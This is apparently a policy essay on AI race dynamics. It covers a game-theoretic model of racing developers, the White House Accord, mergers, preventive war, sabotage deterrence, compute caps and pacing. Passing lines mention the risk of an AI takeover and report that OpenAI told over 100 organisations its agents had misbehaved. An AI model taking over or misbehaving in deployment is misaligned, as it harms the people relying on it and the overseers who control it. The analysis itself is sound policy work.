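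Two effects explain the difference. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, since the other two bear the rest, and this adds 0.5 percentage points to the threshold. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because a head start raises a developer's chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances. A common rule delays all three equally, so it doesn't change those chances.

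| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
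| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a standstill at first. But Gan assumes that each developer's compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months a developer has about 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, and 0.06 per cent of that is more than its entire initial stock.

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk, or 91 per cent. If developers instead had to count all the hazard they create first, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The two forces multiply each other because a developer that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to every reward for speed.

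The table also supports the view that fewer developers make a race slower, but only within a certain range. A merger that reduced three developers to two would cut the risk from 75 to 53 per cent. One that reduced five to four would not lower the risk, because four developers, like five, already spend all the compute they can on capability. These results assume that the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

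### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 per cent risk, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to produce such a race, not how strong the real contest is. If a head start matters half as much, the race lasts 29.4 months and the risk is 49 per cent.

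How much of the difference in risk the contest explains also depends on the level of danger. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent risk at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, and his formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. In this case the contest explains 44 per cent of the difference in risk, averaged over both orders of removal, compared with 65 per cent in the main case. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for the danger to others are enough to make developers spend more than half their compute on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although these do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

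The case for delay depends most on safety knowledge accumulating over time. Without that, a slower takeoff would only mean longer exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If it continued, the totals for every pace would be too low.

Another weakness is that the model leaves out income from customers. A company that hardly improved its products for almost six years would probably struggle to pay for compute that doubled every six months. The 69 months are useful more as evidence that competitors go faster than they would if they set the pace together, and less as a forecast of how long a common rule would last.

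One result seems to contradict the idea that diffusion makes a race worse. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would face the full effect of its research on the shared danger. Three developers would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. But in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

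### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
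- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because developers still gain as much from a head start. Turning the four layers into law, a possibility the Accord mentions, would not change that.

The Accord could still make the race safer. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Developers would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent.

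This conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that the Accord increases safety work but leaves each developer free to set its own pace. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor could slow development by persuading a board to postpone a training run.

Restraint by one company has a limited effect in the same calculations. If one of the three developers alone adopted the research share set by the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three.

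### Merging rival projects

Merging all the developers into one project would remove the contest. With *N* = 1, the threshold in Gan's formula becomes *r*, the same as under a common rule. A single project would also have no rivals to hide safety research from.

The merged project, like a leader with no close rival, would still have other reasons to hurry. In the example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work, a single developer accepts an 18 per cent chance of disaster because it loses out by waiting. Much would depend on who ran the project and what they wanted from it.

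A merger within one country also leaves foreign rivals in the race. If the American companies combined, they could pool their compute and perhaps widen their lead over China, but the Chinese government might see the merger as a bid for dominance. Within the United States, a single project would concentrate power in very few hands. It would also leave fewer independent teams that might notice a mistake or try a different approach to safety.

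OpenAI's leaders have defended competition on similar grounds. Their statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. It also proposes limiting superintelligence, so they evidently think that separate companies can accept a common limit.

Looser arrangements might keep some benefits of a merger while leaving the companies separate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside to address safety risks, and had suggested a coordinated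 plan might come soon.

Competition law could hinder agreements to slow research, because they may resemble agreements to restrict output. Gan points out that American authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards instead of banning them outright. He would treat agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but he does not claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless.

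### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer could also promise to join a rival when the race nears its end. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

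It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI on 26 April and did not repeat the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

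Leaving a promise out of a new document does not formally cancel it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise intact, on 24 June. But in its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. A rival that counted on OpenAI's help would therefore be taking a risk.

Even in its strongest form, the promise would be easy to avoid. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close first, which is hard to establish when the leading models are almost level. A rival that believed the promise would have another reason to hurry, because the first to get close would gain OpenAI's staff and compute in addition to its own lead.

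OpenAI's promise could nevertheless complement Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a significant lead. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped Anthropic, Anthropic might gain that lead. But a third developer that was close behind and had made no such promise could prevent this by continuing to compete.

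## What rivals do when one developer is about to dominate

A company that cannot catch the leader can join it or leave the market, but a state in the same position can also use force. The argument for a dominant leader therefore holds only if rival states do not intervene while the leader gets further ahead.

A private company's lead may alarm rivals as much as a government's. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote a study of how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest add that the American government has contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

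### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement would nearly always leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other, because each hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve to get a better deal. Or they may agree on the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is called a *commitment problem*.

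A commitment problem arises when one state is about to become much stronger. It can offer generous terms today, but later it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to the old terms. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. The declining state may fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

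Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace would save. In a simple case, a leader and a follower divide something worth 1 a year. The leader would win a war with probability *p* today and *p* + *g* from next year on. The winner takes everything, but war permanently destroys a share *w* of it.

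If the follower fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) a year. If it waits, the leader will be able to get (*p* + *g*)(1 − *w*) by fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves the follower with at most 1 − (*p* + *g*)(1 − *w*). When both sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the follower does better by fighting now if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) > 1 − (*p* + *g*)(1 − *w*),

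which simplifies to

*g*(1 − *w*) > *w*.

The follower's decision depends on how much stronger the leader is about to become and on how destructive the war would be, not on the leader's present strength, *p*.

Suppose the two rivals are equally strong today and war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. The follower can expect 0.40 a year from fighting now. If the leader's chance of winning is about to rise to 90 per cent, the leader can then demand 0.72, so waiting would leave the follower with 0.28 and it attacks. If the leader's chance will rise only to 70 per cent, waiting is worth 0.44 and the follower does not attack. A permanent even split of 0.50 each would be better for both than war, but a leader that can get 0.72 will not keep to it.

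| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Smallest rise in the leader's chance of winning that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

A slow shift is less dangerous because the leader has more time to compensate the follower before it is complete. In the example with a rise to 90 per cent, if the leader hands over everything at stake until its rise is complete and both sides discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the follower does better by waiting when the shift takes more than about six years.

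Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to have this effect are extremely rare. AI could be an exception if a research lead reinforces itself, because the whole shift might then happen faster than governments can negotiate compensation.

### Whether AI would shift power that much

A lead in AI matters here only if it improves the leader's chance of getting its way by force. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Fearon himself is more sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary of his essay in the Perry World House volume, he argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

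Even a far stronger power may be unable to control its rivals. In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. If AI gives a similar kind of superiority, the race could end in a tense stand-off between two better-armed powers.

The follower's decision to attack, however, depends on what its government believes, so an exaggerated fear of American AI could lead to war as easily as a justified one. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes them complacent about safety but also less likely to start a preventive war.

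The table suggests that nuclear weapons should prevent such a war, because a nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of what is at stake. But a government may consider losing its independence worse than almost any damage, and it may take a step that risks nuclear war without making it certain. The United States took such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

AI could also give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. Suppose that the side that attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, and that war does each side damage worth 5 per cent of the stakes. Each side can then expect 55 per cent of the stakes from attacking first, and no settlement can give both sides that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, because the powers that went to war in 1914 had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He expects such advantages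 to make other disputes harder to settle.

### Deterring dominance by threatening sabotage

Sabotage harms the attacker far less than war does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, with Schmidt and Wang, argues that the major powers may soon use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from bids for dominance. A state would hold back from building a superintelligence because it expected its rivals to disable the project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it describes incentives that states already have and is not a call to attack anyone.

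The threatened responses range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which Hendrycks and his co-authors treat as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a deterrence regime may emerge by default. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear project in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are good evidence that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but weaker evidence for deterrence, because in each case the threat had failed to stop the programme and the attackers had to act.

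Under Powell's condition, if sabotage destroys only 5 per cent of what is at stake, a shift in power of just over 5 percentage points is enough to justify it. This low threshold makes a threat of sabotage more credible than a threat of war, but it also makes a government more likely to carry it out. The comparison is imperfect because a war in Powell's model settles the matter permanently, while a sabotaged developer can rebuild.

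Deterrence requires each side to know when the other is close to dominance. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not what its computers are doing or how capable the resulting models are. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

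A few spies inside the leading project could supply much of the missing information, and governments could agree in advance on what they would regard as a bid for dominance. But better information also carries a risk, because a government that had underestimated its rival might discover that it had only months left to act.

The RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Algorithms are easy to copy, so a developer that lost a data centre could still keep the knowledge it had gained there.

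But the attacker may only need to delay the leader. If China is six or seven months behind, an attack that stopped American progress for that long could let China catch up. However, the leader would recover, strengthen its defences and perhaps move its work into secret facilities. The follower would then have to attack again with less chance of success, or would have gained only a few months.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better defences could make deterrence more dangerous. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. Two nuclear powers would then be relying on a threat that could start a nuclear war.

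Defenders of the idea can answer that nuclear deterrence has always depended on the fear of escalation, and that the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. But nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack, whereas here a government would have to strike first, against research that may look harmless to everyone else. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country doing this to a nuclear-armed rival in ordinary circumstances, but think it more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

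These objections suggest that the threat of sabotage is an unreliable deterrent, especially when the lead is growing fast and the follower has little time to check what it has learned. They give less reason to expect peace, because a frightened follower might still attempt sabotage even if its threat is too weak to stop the leader. Estimates of that risk vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

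If the rivals' threat works, it also creates a problem for the dominant-leader remedy, because no developer becomes dominant. The leader has to stay close enough to its rivals to avoid provoking them, so it gives up the long lead that was supposed to let it proceed cautiously.

A follower could instead make itself harder to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build resilience and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Such defences would reduce *g* and therefore the reason to attack, although a rival might worry if they also helped the United States to fight.

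### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a period that is a hard test for the theories on both sides. The Soviet Union made the bomb a top priority within weeks of the attack on Hiroshima and tested one in August 1949, even though a large lead should discourage rivals. The United States did not attack during those years, although the commitment problem should push a state to fight before its advantage disappears.

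In this case the leader had the motive for preventive war, because its monopoly was bound to end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider both possibilities for AI. A state might fight to secure the advantages of AI for itself or to deny them to a rival. A careful leader could face the same temptation as the United States did if it used its lead for safety work while a hostile follower caught up. Its motive to stop the follower by force would grow each month.

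Some prominent people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann was still calling for this in 1950. American leaders thought they would lose too much by attacking, and their nuclear monopoly was a smaller advantage than it sounds. The United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe. In Powell's terms, *w* was large. The United States also thought it had more time, since the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

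Several features of the case are likely to carry over to AI. A hostile state with enough resources did not give up when it fell behind, and it learned from the leader's success that the technology worked. Espionage shortened the lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied it. The monopoly also gave the United States only limited control over the Soviet Union, which still imposed communist governments on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

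In other respects, an AI race differs from the early nuclear race. AI can speed up AI research, so a follower that waits may fall further behind, whereas an atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one. Today's rivals could also attack each other's data centres with missiles or over computer networks, while the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy American bomb factories. A follower in an AI race therefore has a stronger motive and better means to act early than the Soviet Union had.

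However, China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities, so open war would be more destructive for both than it would have been for either side in 1949. The peaceful end of the American nuclear monopoly is modest evidence that governments can let a rival catch up. It is weaker evidence that a follower would let a leader pull further ahead, because the Soviet Union never had a good opportunity to stop the United States from doing so.

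### Power without rivals

If rival states do stand by and one developer gains a decisive advantage peacefully, the race ends, but a single company or government then has power that no outsider can check. The leader's extra time for safety testing would not remove this danger, because a system that reliably follows instructions gives more power to whoever issues them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who argued in 2024 for a large American lead, feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Mateusz describes how effective power might pass to a small group of officials and AI developers, corrupt them, and lead them to erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

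The leader could try to reduce this danger and its rivals' fear by promising to share the benefits. Mateusz quotes an essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage and then share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. This would give other countries a reason to join, but the coalition would still decide who qualified and could withdraw the benefits later.

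Sharing could help keep the peace even without a promise if AI makes everyone much richer. In the earlier example, the follower gets 0.28 a year by waiting and 0.40 by fighting. If the leader's AI doubles the total, and a war would prevent that growth, waiting becomes worth 0.56 and the follower has no reason to fight. This works only while the follower can still bargain. A leader that was certain to win a war without losses could take everything, and the follower would then depend on the leader's goodwill however large the total became.

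### How a leader could bind itself

A leader's promise of restraint is credible only if the leader, once dominant, would still want to keep the promise or could not break it. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The gain from breaking the promise may outgrow any penalty, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds.

In the example, the leader has to leave the follower at least 0.40 a year to avoid an attack, but will later be able to reduce that to 0.28. Breaking the promise would therefore gain it 0.12 a year, or 12 per cent of everything at stake. The harm to its reputation is unlikely to be as large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments can punish the leader only if it still needs something from them.

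The follower has more reason to doubt the leader's promise because governments change. If each new administration has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that five in a row keep it is 59 per cent. The follower may also expect the prospect of overwhelming power to change the intentions of those in office.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which the follower is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the follower in the example expects an even split unless all three turn out to be true. It will then keep the peace as long as it puts the chance of all three below about 45 per cent. A promise that reduced its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent could prevent a war without being fully believable. The promise may not have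 to last for ever if the follower expects to catch up.

The leader could also limit what it is able to do. Patell and Guest's proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware mechanisms to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This would also offer some protection against a dictator at home. But outsiders would need to verify that the AI would refuse, and to know that the leader could not secretly retrain it.

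States have sometimes given up strength to avoid a war, for example through demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes (Chadefaux 2011, *Bargaining over power*). Fearon points out that a rising state may avoid attack by transferring or limiting the sources of its new power. An AI leader could do the same by accepting outside control of its largest computing centres or by sharing its technology under a pact, though each step that reassured its rivals would also make it less dominant.

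The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken control of atomic energy, and the United States would have disposed of its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy the bombs first. Neither would accept the other's order, because each would have been vulnerable if the other had stopped halfway. An AI leader might have a better chance of reaching an agreement if it made its offer before it had a decisive advantage, while rivals could still respond to a broken promise.

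## What a cap limits, and what it does to the gap

How much an AI leader would give up by making an offer like the Baruch Plan depends on what the agreement limits. The case for a cap assumes that followers keep advancing until they reach the same limit as the leader, which closes the gap. Some caps would do this, but others would slow everyone down and leave the leader as far ahead as before.

### Four things a cap can limit

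A cap on *compute per training run* limits how many calculations developers can use to train any single model. A cap on *total research compute* covers all their training runs and experiments together. A cap on the *rate of growth* lets compute or capability rise only by a certain amount each year. A cap on *capability reached* requires developers to stop when a model passes an agreed level on tests.

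In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on research compute. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and only a limited share could go into making models more capable. In one example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The company keeps all its chips and may earn more, so it could slow development without running out of money.

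Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to set up a more durable agreement.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as control over when AI above a specified level of capability arrives. A cap on capability is a direct way to attempt this. But it needs a measure that everyone accepts, and a developer may discover only after training that a model is over the limit. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, or how badly they predict text before further training turns them into assistants. This measure leaves out what a model gains from that further training and from using tools.

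Holding back finished models for longer safety tests limits none of these four things, and it affects the gap differently. ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best public American and Chinese models might then hardly change, while the gap between their best internal models could grow.

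### Which caps close the gap

Suppose a leader has 9 units of research compute and a follower has 1, and both would triple their compute every year without a cap. Each cell in the table gives the leader's compute first, then the follower's.

| Rule | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 and 1 | 27 and 3 | 81 and 9 | 243 and 27 |
| Same ceiling of 9 for both | 9 and 1 | 9 and 3 | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
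| Both cut their compute by half, then grow freely | 4.5 and 0.5 | 13.5 and 1.5 | 40.5 and 4.5 | 121.5 and 13.5 |
| Both may grow by 50% a year | 9 and 1 | 13.5 and 1.5 | 20.3 and 2.3 | 30.4 and 3.4 |
| Only the leader is held to 50% a year | 9 and 1 | 13.5 and 3 | 20.3 and 9 | 30.4 and 27 |

Under an equal ceiling the follower draws level in two years, because tripling twice multiplies its compute by nine. In general, a follower that starts with 1/*R* of the ceiling and multiplies its compute by *g* each year reaches the ceiling after

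log *R* / log *g*

years. If a shortage of chips let it grow by only 50 per cent a year, it would need 5.4 years. A higher ceiling postpones parity without preventing it. With a ceiling of 27, the leader arrives after one year and the follower after three.

A proportional cut and a limit on growth both keep the ratio at 9 to 1, but the limit on growth also lengthens the lead in time, here from two years to 5.4. A limit on the share of compute used for research also preserves the ratio, provided both developers used the same share before. Under any of these caps the leader could still become dominant, only later, so they cannot reassure a rival as an equal ceiling might.

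A cap that binds only the leader can let the follower overtake, as happens early in the fourth year in the last row. If instead both developers spent 64 per cent of their compute on research, and Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent limit applied only to the leader, the leader's research compute would fall from nine times the follower's to about 2.1 times (9 × 15/64).

### What a ceiling on training leaves open

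The strictest detailed proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in any training run, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> to train an existing model further. They would also monitor smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup>.

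Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train GPT-4, 20 times the proposed ceiling. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the ceiling to train its V3 model in 2024. Because both countries' leading developers have already passed the ceiling, they would be level in new training runs from the first day, rather than after two years as in the example.

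They would still be unequal in some ways. The draft aims to preserve access to today's safe AI applications, so whoever had the best existing models might keep that advantage for some time. The country with more chips could also run more copies of its models and more small experiments.

Better algorithms would let developers reach higher capability under the ceiling. The growth rates that Korinek and his co-author reported (4.1 times a year for compute and ten times for effective compute) imply that better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about 2.4 a year. At that rate, three and a half years of progress would make up for a more than 20-fold shortfall in compute. A developer that trained at MIRI's ceiling in late 2026 could therefore roughly match the original GPT-4 of March 2023. After five more years, the same ceiling would allow the equivalent of over 80 times as much compute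 as in late 2026.

This is why MIRI's draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such a ban is much harder to define than a limit on calculations, because a method that makes AI training cheaper may begin as ordinary work on software efficiency.

A ceiling on spending would erode faster still. In an older projection by CNAS, an American think tank, better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model to any given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years. Under a ceiling on the number of calculations, better hardware makes the permitted calculations cheaper but does not allow more of them.

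Once compute per run is equal, the developer with the best algorithms is ahead. Followers often hope to lead in algorithms because scarce compute forces them to be efficient. ChinaTalk doubts they will, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster. Developers with more compute can test more ideas, and a cap on individual training runs would leave most of that advantage in place.

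### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have agreed on unequal limits before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at great expense. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
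|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also stopped nearly all construction of new capital ships for ten years. The United States gave up the most, because it had the money and the shipyards to outbuild everyone. It first offered to scrap 30 capital ships, built or under construction, totaling about 845,000 tons. The offer was easier to make because Congress had little wish to pay for such a fleet.

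Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American tonnage, although its naval planners wanted 70 per cent to be sure of defeating an American fleet that crossed the Pacific. It had good reason to sign. An unlimited race against American industry would have left it much further behind. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so Japan would be stronger near home than the ratio suggests. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew that it would settle for 60 per cent.

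The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on their number, and the navies began to build cruisers close to the maximum size. By 1930 Japan had built or started 12 with eight-inch guns, and in 1929 the American Congress had authorised 15. Negotiators failed to agree on cruiser limits in Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

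The treaty suggests that a follower may accept a cap that keeps it behind, if it expects to do worse without one and gets something in return. The treaty also stopped the race in battleships for over a decade, although some of the effort shifted to other ships. A cap on AI compute may contain a race less well, because a better algorithm can directly replace compute, while a cruiser could not take the place of a battleship in a fleet action.

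### Slowing down while staying ahead

A leader that cannot get an agreement might slow down alone, as long as it keeps enough of an advantage. Parrack (2026) argues that the United States is in this position in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published in October by the research group Forethought. The essay assumes the safety case for a slowdown and examines how much a slowdown would harm national security. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean slowing AI research, for example by capping research compute, without slowing deployment.

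The argument starts from the estimate that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack considers this multiyear lead more valuable than the few months' lead of American models, because a rival could close much of the model gap overnight by stealing models or methods. Slower development would also give American companies time to improve their security, which is not on track to withstand a hostile state.

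Research speed grows more slowly than compute because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, which makes research hard to do in parallel. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These figures fit a rule in which speed rises with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87), so doubling compute would make research about 1.4 times as fast.

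If the Chinese company put all its compute into research, the American company could match it with 29 per cent of its own. It could instead use 57 per cent for research, which would give it twice its rival's research compute and a growing lead, and put the other 43 per cent into safety and security.

The rest of America's compute could run AI systems in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much compute as China for deployment ((9 − 0.5)/0.5). This assumes that only one American project matches China's research. If four American companies each matched the whole Chinese effort, the figure would be 14.

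Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow developers down at all. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A steadier developer could avoid some of these setbacks. But the evidence comes mainly from one company's bad year, and a rival that had fewer accidents would still gain from going faster.

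### How the compute argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The 3.5 to 1 advantage is between single companies. If four equal Chinese companies merged their projects, the combined project would have slightly more compute than the American leader, and the difference in research speed would disappear. The United States would still have far more compute in total, but its government would have to persuade or force competing companies to combine it.

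Another objection is that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute, and about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models, by renting chips in other countries. To restrict this supply, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November that requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre where Chinese companies can use more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk expects the rule to have a large effect if it is enforced, but doubts that the department will enforce it.

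Early signs suggest that the rule hurts Chinese AI developers. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the president of Tencent, a Chinese technology group, expects slower training and delayed updates. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek have fewer chips in stock and no other business to support them. But middlemen may find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large number of less advanced Nvidia chips are reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

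A moderate leak would shorten the lead without ending it. If China's compute doubled and America's stayed the same, America's advantage would fall from 9 times to 4.5 times. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would shorten the lead by 3.6 months.

The danger is greater over a longer period. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft writes that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025. These machines print the circuits on most advanced chips. If China keeps buying them at that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. A slowdown that relies on compute therefore works better as a plan for a few years than as a permanent arrangement.

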